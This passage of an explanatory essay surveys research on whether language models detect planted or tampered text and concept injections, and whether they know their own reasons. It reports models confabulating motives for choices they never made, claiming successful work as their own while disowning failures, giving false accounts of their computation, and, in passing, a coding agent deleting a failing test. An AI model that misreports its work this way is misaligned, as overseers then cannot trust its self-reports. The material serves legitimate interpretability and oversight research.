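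In another version, Wu had the models give only the letter of their choice, without reasons. Acceptance of the false claim then rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, most strikingly in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six still rejected the claim almost every time. Wu writes in the abstract that removing the reasoning raises acceptance from near zero to over 50%, which fits DeepSeek-R1 but not the fifteen models as a group.

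This version doesn't test memory either, because the model could still read the letter. Removing the reasons only reduced the amount of text that conflicted with the user's claim. A test of memory would have to remove the letter as well. Even then, a model that named the same option again might have worked it out from the question a second time rather than remembered it.

Wu also tested open social pressure, in which the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. A model that gives in is not necessarily mistaken about what it chose before, so the same model can correct a user who misreports its choice and still abandon that choice when the user disagrees with it.

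Wu reports that models accepted the false claim more often when their preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as weak if it differed from the human annotator's choice, which does not directly measure how strongly the model favoured one answer.

### Sticking with an answer because of its label

A model also treats an answer differently if the conversation labels it as the model's own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave them advice from a fictitious second model, and let them answer again. Sometimes the model could still see its original answer, and sometimes the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

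Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see the original and in 32.5% when it could not. The gap disappeared in another experiment, where the researchers told Gemma that the original answer had come from a different model. Gemma then changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when the original was visible and in 31.3% when it was hidden. Seeing the original therefore made Gemma less likely to change its answer only when it was told that the original was its own. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) found a much smaller effect of the same kind. Across 40 model versions, models rated a text an average of 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was attributed to them than when it was attributed to another model.

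A model can still reject an answer labelled as its own. Kumaran and colleagues also asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task easy enough for it to get right every time, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it must have been checking the answer against the question. This check can catch a planted mistake, but it helps less when the planted answer is correct or the question is a matter of taste.

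Kumaran and colleagues also found that models give too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends A. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in B should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%.

When its original answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as the rule requires. Seeing the original answer raised its confidence, which masked this effect. After subtracting that boost, the researchers still estimated a fall about twice the required size. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence by about the right amount. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, which would also help explain why the models in Wu's experiment gave in so easily.

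### Changing a word while the model writes

Cetoli tested whether 19 open models, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, remark on tampering when nobody asks about it. Each model answered 100 factual questions, and software replaced every "the" in the answer with another word or phrase. Testing 101 replacements on each question gave 10,100 trials per model.

Cetoli measured the average surprisal of the eight tokens after a replacement. A token's surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so less probable tokens have higher surprisal. In all 19 models, the average was higher than in a normal answer to the same question, by 0.06 to 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means the tokens were typically a little over half as probable as usual.

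An odd word makes the next words harder to predict whoever wrote it, so this rise doesn't show that the models detected interference. Putting the same corrupted text in a user's message would help distinguish a reaction to the odd word from a reaction to tampering. The size of the rise also didn't indicate how often a model would comment on the word. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise and remarked on the odd word in 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had a rise of only 0.18 and remarked on it in 46%.

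Most replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the substituted word. Between 12% and 48%, depending on the model, still gave the correct answer. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been substituted. When models did explain the word, they usually called it a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake by the user. For example, when Qwen2.5-14B was asked how many letters are in the English alphabet and "doormat" was substituted into its answer, it told the user, "you likely meant 'English alphabet'".

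Even replies that Cetoli counted as recognizing a substitution could get the cause wrong. Qwen2.5-72B began a list of the days of the week with "Hammock, Monday, Tuesday". It called this a small typo and said "hammock" should be replaced with "Sunday", but it had been about to write "the".

A correct explanation was also hard to write because the software kept replacing "the" while the model commented on the problem. One model produced the sentence "Lantern is replaced with lantern", so a model that recognized the substitution might have been unable to name the missing word. The models were also fairly small, several ran at reduced numerical precision, and their reasoning modes may not have been on. Other language models judged the replies. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a large commercial model would report if someone asked it directly.

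### Planted answers to harmless questions

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked directly whether models notice when a choice credited to them is not theirs. The team, which included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked eight models simple questions of taste, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. For each model, the team kept only the questions that it answered the same way in all seven rewordings.

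They then planted text in favour of the other option. This text was part of a reasoning trace, about the first 25 words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply. After the model continued from there, they asked whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and told it to answer "me" or "not me".

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the planted reasoning traces, 35% of the planted openings and 9% of the planted complete replies. It never disowned text it had written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the planted reasoning traces but disowned up to 4% of its own text. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 detected almost nothing.

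More helpful questions improved detection considerably. With the most effective prompting, Opus 4.5 detected about 95% of planted reasoning traces. Detection of planted complete replies also improved but stayed far below that level. Detection got worse when the question did not mention tampering.

Some of this success came from the experiment's design. Wang and colleagues could not plant text in Opus's hidden reasoning, so they put it in the visible reply between markers that Opus rarely uses for casual questions. When Opus explained how it had detected a planted trace, it cited an unusual format or structure 97% of the time. For planted openings, it most often said the wording did not sound like its own.

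These explanations could be confabulated, but other results also suggest that Opus relied on style. Opus had written the planted passages in separate conversations, on the researchers' instructions. When the researchers gave it five of its normal replies to imitate, its detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%, respectively. When they had the passages rewritten in pirate slang or other extreme styles, Opus detected about 90% of them. Opus seems to notice when a passage is unlike its usual writing, but only experiments on its activations can establish whether some trace of its earlier state also helps.

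In 28% of the trials with a complete planted reply, Opus returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as planted. In one of these conversations, the planted reply favoured an open-plan office over a private nook. Opus switched to the nook and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." It had not given that first answer, so it was supplying a motive for a choice it never made. People in choice-blindness experiments usually defend the swapped choice as their own, whereas Opus rejected the choice but still treated it as one it had made.

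Models also have trouble recognizing changes to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning traces of four open models and warned them that this might have happened. The models mostly did only slightly better than guessing, even when the researchers had deleted half of the trace or replaced it with another model's. On one set of difficult exam questions, they detected edits to another model's reasoning about as well as edits to their own. This suggests they were looking for anything odd, as an outside reader would.

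In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took conversations from public datasets, replaced one of the assistant's turns and asked each model how likely it was that the turn came from a different source. The newest models they tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, would rate a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original turn about 80% and 66% of the time, respectively. But the models had not written the original turns either, so this measures how well they spot a turn that doesn't fit. When the researchers only asked models to continue the conversations, fewer than 1% of replies mentioned tampering.

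### Claiming successful work

In longer tasks, a model may also judge whether work is its own by how well it turned out. Wang and colleagues had six models attempt 50 software repairs. They then showed each model transcripts of its own and other models' attempts, all presented as its own earlier turns, and asked who had written them.

They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on its own work and on other models' work, so guessing gives 50%. On the baseline question, which asked whether the model had written the messages or someone had inserted them, Opus 4.5 scored 80%, Opus 4.6 scored 54% and GPT-5.2 scored 41%. Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful repairs. Its score rose to 86% when the question described how someone could insert text and what signs to look for. Asking Opus 4.5 to reason before answering lowered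 its score to 52%.

Some models, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim authorship of a successful repair than a failed one. After reading a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini said, "I remember the whole thinking process." Wang and colleagues suggest that such a model may partly be assigning credit for the result when asked about authorship. This would be a serious problem for anyone investigating a mistake, because the model would be most likely to disown the failed work they need it to explain.

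Many of the answers models give about authorship mostly reflect a habit of saying yes or a habit of saying no. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models judged whether they had written a piece of code. GPT-5 did not say yes to any of 1,668 items, while Grok and Gemini said yes to between 58% and 97%, depending on the test. Across all models and tests, balanced accuracy ranged from 49.4% to 58.2%.

Some models recognize their own writing. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct can very accurately tell its own text from text by people and other models, even when given only a sentence or two. A model's output can also depend on who wrote the preceding text, even when nothing is said about authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models trained as assistants were more certain about their next words after their own text than after another model's.

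*AwarenessBench* (2026) calls this kind of recognition "amnesic authorship attribution", because a model can do it from patterns in the text without recalling having written it. Similarly, you can tell from the handwriting that a note you have forgotten is probably yours, but not what you were thinking when you wrote it.

The problem persists in newer open models. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports a test that asked 25 models, including Qwen3.8-27B, whether they, the user or the system had written the previous message. Seven passed by naming themselves as the author at least 10 percentage points more often for their own messages than for anyone else's.

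### How much to believe "that was mine"

If a model rarely detects planted text, its claim to have written something is weak evidence. Suppose that 10% of the assistant's turns in a set of conversations came from somewhere else, and that the model detects 35% of those and never disowns its own, as Opus 4.5 did with planted openings.

Out of 1,000 turns, 100 are foreign and 900 are the model's own. The model disowns 35 of the foreign turns and claims the other 65, along with all 900 of its own. The chance that a turn is foreign after the model has said "that was mine" is therefore

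65 / (65 + 900) ≈ 6.7%.

If the model says it wrote a turn, the chance that it didn't falls only from 10% to 6.7%. But if it says "not mine", the question is settled, because it was right every time it gave that answer.

The next table shows how the result changes with the model's accuracy, again assuming that 10% of turns are foreign. The first three detection rates are close to Opus 4.5's rates for complete earlier replies, planted openings, and planted reasoning traces under the most effective prompting. The 5% false-alarm rate is hypothetical.

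| Foreign turns detected | Own turns wrongly disowned | Chance the turn is foreign after "mine" | Chance the turn is foreign after "not mine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0% | 9.2% | 100% |
| 35% | 0% | 6.7% | 100% |
| 95% | 0% | 0.6% | 100% |
| 35% | 5% | 7.1% | 44% |

In the last row, the model wrongly disowns 45 of its own 900 turns and correctly disowns 35 foreign ones, so "not mine" is wrong more often than right. An investigator therefore can't assume that because the test of harmless preferences produced no false alarms, other work won't either. Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful repairs under some wordings of the question. If a model tends to disown failures, "not mine" would be especially weak evidence after a repair has gone wrong.

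## Does a model consult its earlier state when it says "I meant that"?

Some models do consult their earlier state, at least when asked about a word or topic they have just produced. When researchers changed a model's stored activations from before a word but left the text alone, the model switched from denying that it meant the word to saying that it did. The same experiments show that this claim can be false, and that the model may invent a reason for a word it never chose.

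Suppose a model reads a sentence about a crooked painting, the transcript shows that it answered "bread", and the user asks whether it meant to say that. The model could reread the sentence, work out what it would probably have said, and conclude that "bread" was an accident. Or it could check what it had computed before the answer. Lindsey describes these as two ends of a range, because a model can draw on any stage of its processing between the raw words and a finished prediction.

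Rereading requires no privileged access, since anyone with the transcript could do it. It probably explains much of what models do in ordinary conversations. Wang and colleagues found that whether a model flags planted text in these conversations depends mainly on style. Rereading is also hard to distinguish from consulting an earlier state in this setting, because the same text normally produces the same activations. To separate the two, an experimenter has to make the stored activations differ from those the text would normally produce.

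### An odd word and a forged plan

Lindsey gave Claude models a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked for the word that came to mind. He then prefilled the answer with a randomly chosen word and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

He then used concept injection, which means adding a pattern that stands for a concept to a model's activations. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. If h is the model's activation at some layer and v is this pattern, the injection replaces h with

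h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Lindsey made this change only at the tokens of the sentence, which come before the planted word. The conversation looked exactly the same as before, but Claude Opus 4.1 now said that it had meant to say "bread".

The model also explained why bread had come to mind. The explanation was so odd that the model backed away from it partway through. In another example, with a different word, the model confidently gave a more plausible explanation. Both explanations were confabulated, because Lindsey had supplied the word and the concept in each case.

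He repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and used another model to judge whether each reply claimed or disowned the word. The conditions distinguish between the two explanations fairly well.

| What Lindsey changed | Expected if the model only rereads the words | Expected if it consults its stored state | What Opus 4.1 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Disowns the word | Disowns the word | Usually disowned it |
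| Added the matching concept to the sentence | Disowns the word | Claims it more often | Claimed it more often |
| Added a random other concept to the sentence | Disowns the word | Disowns the word | No comparable change |
| Added the matching concept to the question that followed | Disowns the word | Disowns the word | No similar change |

The model claimed it had meant the word only when the matching concept was active before the word. Injecting a random concept did not produce the claim, which rules out a general effect of disturbing the activations. Injecting "bread" into the later question also failed, so it is not enough for the concept to be active while the model answers.

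The injection might instead have made the model misread the sentence as being about bread, so Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy the sentence. In a related experiment with the same kind of prompt, Opus 4.1 could name an injected word and still copy the sentence correctly at intermediate injection strengths.

The effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the concept slightly past the halfway point of the network's layers. It did not appear when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through, where Opus 4.1 was best at naming injected concepts. Judging whether a word was intended therefore seems to rely on a different mechanism from naming an injected concept, and a model that is good at one may be poor at the other.

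Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects of the Claude models tested, and many others showed smaller ones. Lindsey compared the models at whichever layer and strength worked best for each, so the results indicate what each model can do under favourable conditions, but not how often it consults its earlier state in normal use.

The experiment shows that the model used more than the words, because the words never changed. It shows less clearly that the model looked up a finished plan to say "bread". The injected pattern was stored with the sentence, so when asked, the model could have made a new guess about which word the sentence suggested, and the altered activations would have made "bread" a more likely guess. Lindsey speculates that an attention mechanism compares the word in the transcript with the model's earlier prediction.

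The injected state was also not a prior intention in the full sense, because it did not help to produce the word. Opus 4.1's claim reflected that state, much as the brain-surgery patients believed they had moved after an electrode made them want to move.

### Swapping the record of the prompt

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for the same kind of check using activations that a model had produced on its own. They paired each of eight open requests, such as one to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, with a specific request of the same length in tokens, such as one to describe haggis. They then collected 50 answers to each open request. The model trained as an assistant mostly gave answers on a few topics, so the request alone largely settled the topic before the first word. The version without that training spread its answers more widely in all eight cases.

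Going against that choice had a lasting effect. When the researchers began the answer to the open request with "Haggis is", the assistant was less certain about its next few hundred tokens than when the same words began an answer to the request for haggis. The untrained version showed the opposite pattern, presumably because the opening narrowed what could follow.

The researchers then told Llama-3.1-70B to answer a request and afterwards say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When they let it answer an open request freely, it correctly said that nobody had. They replaced the stored keys and values for the open request with those from the paired specific request. For example, if the model had chosen to write about pizza, its stored record of the request now came from the request about haggis. After the swap, the model said that its own opening had been prefilled. Asvin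 G. and Lindsey produced this false report in all eight topics, but swapping the record at the first word of the answer worked in only five.

The researchers could also make the model accept prefilled text as its own. They used the five topics in which the model reliably noticed a short prefill, giving the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they swapped in the record of the matching specific request, this probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

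The most informative swaps came after the model had finished its answer. An earlier swap could change how the model processes each word of the answer, and the verdict might then depend on those changes. A late swap can affect only what the model computes after the answer. Late swaps still reversed the verdict, so the model must have consulted the stored record of the request when it was about to give that verdict.

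This check seems to be separate from the model's uncertainty about foreign text. Asvin G. and Lindsey divided the effect of the swap into a part related to surprise and uncertainty and an unrelated part. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the second reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore react to a planted word without being able to report it. This may be why Cetoli found that the models most disturbed by a substituted word were not the ones that mentioned it most.

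However, the swap replaced the record of the whole request, so the model was in effect judging a conversation in which someone had asked about haggis and received an answer about pizza. An outsider reading that conversation would also suspect the answer. The result shows that the model's verdict depends on what it has stored about the request, but it doesn't show whether the verdict depends on a plan to write about haggis or an instruction to do so. A cleaner test would take the replacement record from another request that leaves the choice of food open, worded so that the model chooses a different food.

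Lindsey's experiment with "bread" does better on this point because he did not bring in a record of a different request, but models never encounter injected patterns in normal use. Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested the verdicts in only one model, a fairly old one, with short and simple prompts. They say they don't know what happens in long agent tasks, where a model's own words alternate with files and the output of tools.

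### Can models notice an injected concept at all?

These results are part of a wider dispute over what models can report about their own activations. In the experiment that started it, Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. Claude models in public use almost never reported an injection when there was none, and Lindsey counted no false alarms in 100 such trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

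An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B. After adjusting for the model's usual preference for "no", they measured up to 97.3% accuracy at detecting injections. But the same injections pushed the model just as strongly towards "yes" when asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two questions had a correlation of 0.999, so the model's yes-or-no answers were not evidence that it had detected anything.

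Lindsey had run a similar control on Claude and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. A general lean towards "yes" also would not explain the "bread" results, since the matching concept had an effect that random concepts did not.

Hahami and colleagues also asked questions that a model could not get right just by leaning towards "yes". When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both abilities disappeared when they injected the concept in later layers. Hahami and colleagues call this partial introspection. Even though a small model's yes-or-no answers seemed uninformative, it could still use information about its altered states.

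### A sense that something is unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that detecting an injection requires information that is not in the text, but they question what the model is detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a model could answer correctly by detecting only that its state is unusual.

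They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept, but injected nothing. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway. They then asked the models to identify whether there had been an injection, a manipulation of the prompt or no intervention. Llama performed close to chance and tended to choose injection, while Qwen strongly favoured no intervention. Gemma-3-27B had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three.

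A model can detect injections without representing its states as its own. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. This rule could be very accurate without anything that deserves to be called self-monitoring. They don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect training could teach models to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

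A general sense of strangeness does not explain the "bread" experiment well. Adding a foreign pattern to the activations should make the model's state stranger, so the model should disown the word at least as often as before. Instead, it disowned the word less often when the added pattern was the matching concept. Strangeness could explain this only if the model detected whether the word was strange given what it had stored earlier, which is close to consulting an earlier prediction. Singh and colleagues' argument still counts against calling this self-awareness, because a model could make the comparison without representing the stored prediction as its own intention.

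### "Apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models often detect that a concept has been injected without identifying which one. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave any false alarms in trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). At the best layer, Qwen detected the injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but its highest rate for naming the right concept was 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming the concept.

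"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Qwen also gave "apple" a 97% probability when told to name a word, but only 2.4% when told to pick a random one.

Several other results suggest that the models detect injected concepts in one way and name them in another. When Lederman and Mahowald made the injected word visible earlier in the conversation, naming improved more than detection did. When they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, detection barely changed, but the model named the correct concept much less often for injections in the later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, after about 43 words compared with about 12 at one of the layers tested. This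 fits a model that detects a disturbance, guesses at its content, and is sometimes right because the continuing injection makes it more likely to mention the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of human introspection. On their account, the model detects something unusual but then makes up what it was. The detection rates are probably somewhat inflated by a readiness to agree. At one of the settings that worked well, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims.

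These findings may be consistent with Lindsey's, because judging whether a given word matches a stored state could be much easier than naming the state unaided, just as people often recognize a name they could not recall. Without that difference, a model that could not tell one injected concept from another should not have treated "bread" and a random concept differently. If the difference exists, a model's answer to "did you mean to say 'bread'?" could deserve more trust than its answer to "what were you going to say?"

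### Looking for the mechanism

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a study that Lindsey helped to supervise, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked inside Gemma3-27B to see how a report of an injection arises. They found "gate" features that normally push the model to answer "No" when someone asks about an injected thought. An injection activates many other features, which the researchers call evidence carriers. Each responds to certain kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gates. Once the gates are weak enough, the model can report the injection.

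When the researchers returned the main gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to the levels seen during an injection but injected no concept, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore help cause the report, and an experimenter can use them to produce a false report.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concept patterns trigger detection only because they point in a direction that makes the model say yes. If so, reversing such a pattern should stop it from triggering detection. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain. Macar and colleagues agree with Lederman and Mahowald that detecting a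 concept and naming it rely largely on different mechanisms.

The ability to detect an injection seems to come from a particular kind of training. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B have published versions from each stage of its training. The model still couldn't tell the difference after it was trained to imitate good answers, and began to do so only after a later stage that taught it to prefer better answers to worse ones.

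Models may also detect more than their answers show. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained pattern to the activations raised detection by about 75 percentage points for concepts not used to train it, without adding false alarms.

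None of this fully answers Singh and colleagues. Many different disturbances weaken the same "No", so the mechanism detects disturbances in general, and obsessive instructions in a prompt might well trigger it too. The study gives good evidence that the report depends on the model's internal state, but not that the model can tell how that state came about. It also examined reports of injected thoughts, and the same gates may not decide whether a model says it meant a word, since that judgement was most sensitive to a different layer in Lindsey's experiment.

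### A hidden "yes"

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) extended vgel's test of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from "cat" to nine concepts, again removing each injected pattern before asking the model about it. Asked directly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%. When the prompt included a document about how models can use their earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% when nothing had been injected.

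The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token, as though that layer were the last. In some conditions, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the final two or three layers. A user who saw only the model's "no" would not know that "yes" had been so probable in earlier layers.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found information in the model about which concept had been injected. They asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list and measured how much information its choice gave about the right answer. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, measured in one of the last layers. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

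This is evidence that something about the content survives. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognizing them as part of its earlier state. A leftover pattern for "death" could make the model more likely to choose "death" from a list, much as it would make the model more likely to mention death.

The result also depends heavily on wording. The model did about as well when the prompt contained the false claim that researchers had retrained it, which again suggests that it could not identify what kind of interference had occurred. The document about earlier states also helped Qwen2.5-72B, but it reduced Llama-3.3-70B's average accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A prompt that draws out a hidden signal in one model may therefore not work in another.

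Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, in *Did I See It or Think It?*, that a model can report the content of an injection. They injected concepts into models that accept images as well as text. Gemma-3-27B named the exact concept in 31% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. Most of the correct answers therefore cannot be explained by the injection making the model more likely to say the word. Gemma reported an injection in three of 972 trials without one. Four of the other five models did no better when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind, and the fifth did not follow the instructions for that comparison.

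Even Gemma often got the source wrong. Given a blank grey image, it said in 23% of trials that it could see the injected object, and in 51% when the injection was twice as strong. When the image showed a different object, its rate of correct reports fell from 35% to 3%. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported injected thoughts for 93% of the pictures of objects. Shown an apple, for example, it reported the thought "temptation". Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues recommend checking the source a model gives for a concept separately from the concept itself. The same applies to "I meant that", which implies both that a word matches an earlier state and that the state produced the word.

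### A plan without a reason

The evidence that a model's stated intention is linked to its earlier state concerns what the model was about to say, usually one word or topic in the previous turn. No comparable experiment has tested whether an agent consults its earlier state when explaining a decision it made hours and hundreds of steps earlier.

Even for a single word, a match between the word and the model's stored state does not prove that the model wrote it. One of Lindsey's test sentences was "Fresh bread was baking in the oven." If someone prefilled "bread" after that sentence, the model might well say it had meant the word, since it could easily have been about to write "bread" itself. It would be wrong about where the word came from, even if it had planned to write it.

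Ordinary users cannot inject patterns into a commercial model's activations, so mainly those who run the model can carry out this kind of deliberate forgery. But the record can also change without anyone trying to deceive, as when software removes a reasoning trace or summarizes a conversation. The model may then consult the new activations as it would have consulted the originals, and report a plan it did not have when it acted.

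The link also gave Opus 4.1 no information about why it had meant "bread." Its claim to have meant "bread" had some basis, since the claim changed when Lindsey changed the model's earlier state. But its explanation of how bread had come to mind left out the real cause, which was Lindsey's injection. If the coding agent that deleted a failing test has the same kind of link, it might correctly report that it was going to delete the test and still give a false reason.

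## Do models know their own reasons better than outside observers do?

Sometimes they do, but the advantage is usually small. A model's explanations can help an observer predict what it will do next, but another model's explanations often help almost as much. In one case, researchers traced the calculation behind a model's answer and found that the model had explained it incorrectly, giving the explanation most outsiders would have guessed.

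Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two parallel routes, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining them gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. It had not used that method. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but learns to do them by a different process.

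Nisbett and Wilson's observers matched the reports of people who had read the job applicant's file, and an outsider could likewise have matched Claude's explanation of how it adds. That false explanation could still help predict the model's answers. Someone who believed it would expect the model to answer 96 when adding 37 and 59, and would probably be right. Most experiments on models' explanations judge them by how well they predict behaviour. These experiments can show whether an explanation identifies what affects the answer, but not whether it describes the steps the model takes to reach it.

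### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced the comparison that later researchers have argued over. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, without reasoning in writing first. For example, a model might be asked to predict the second letter of its answer if it were given a certain list of animals to continue. The researchers then gave it the list and checked its prediction.

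Models predicted their own behaviour poorly without training, so Binder and colleagues trained each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If a model's knowledge of itself came only from these examples, the second model should have predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did.

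On tasks that the training had not covered, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

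The researchers then changed how GPT-4o behaved by training it on another model's answers, without any questions about itself. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7%. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out internally what it would answer and then reads off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

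These predictions concern what a model would say, not why. Binder and colleagues came closer to asking about reasons when they had models predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%, so Llama no longer had an advantage in predicting its own behavior.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

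A model might predict its own behavior well simply because nothing else resembles it so closely. A woman can probably guess her identical twin's taste in films better than a stranger can by thinking about her own taste, even though she has no access to her sister's mind. A fair test of privileged access therefore needs to compare the model with an outsider that closely resembles it.

Some months before the temperature experiment, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran such a test on 21 open models. Some of these differed only in the random numbers that their training started from. For each pair of sentences, the researchers first measured which one a model found more likely:

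Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P(S) is the probability that the model gives to sentence S. They then asked the model questions such as which was the better English sentence. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should follow its own Δ more closely than a near twin's.

Song and colleagues found no such effect. A model's answers followed the probabilities of similar models more closely than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word, gave the same result, even with strings of random words where no choice was correct.

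Song and colleagues suggest that Binder's group found an advantage because it had trained its models to predict themselves and had not controlled for similarity. The two results are compatible, since Binder's models also did poorly before training. Song and colleagues' questions may also have missed some self-knowledge, because a model can answer which sentence is better English using general knowledge of grammar, without drawing on its own probabilities.

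### Explanations that help an observer predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations rather than predictions. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model sees this judgment and guesses what the first model will say about a patient who differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation names what mattered, the guess made with it should be right more often.

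The researchers call their measure normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. An NSG of zero means that the explanation didn't help, and a negative one means that it misled the predictor.

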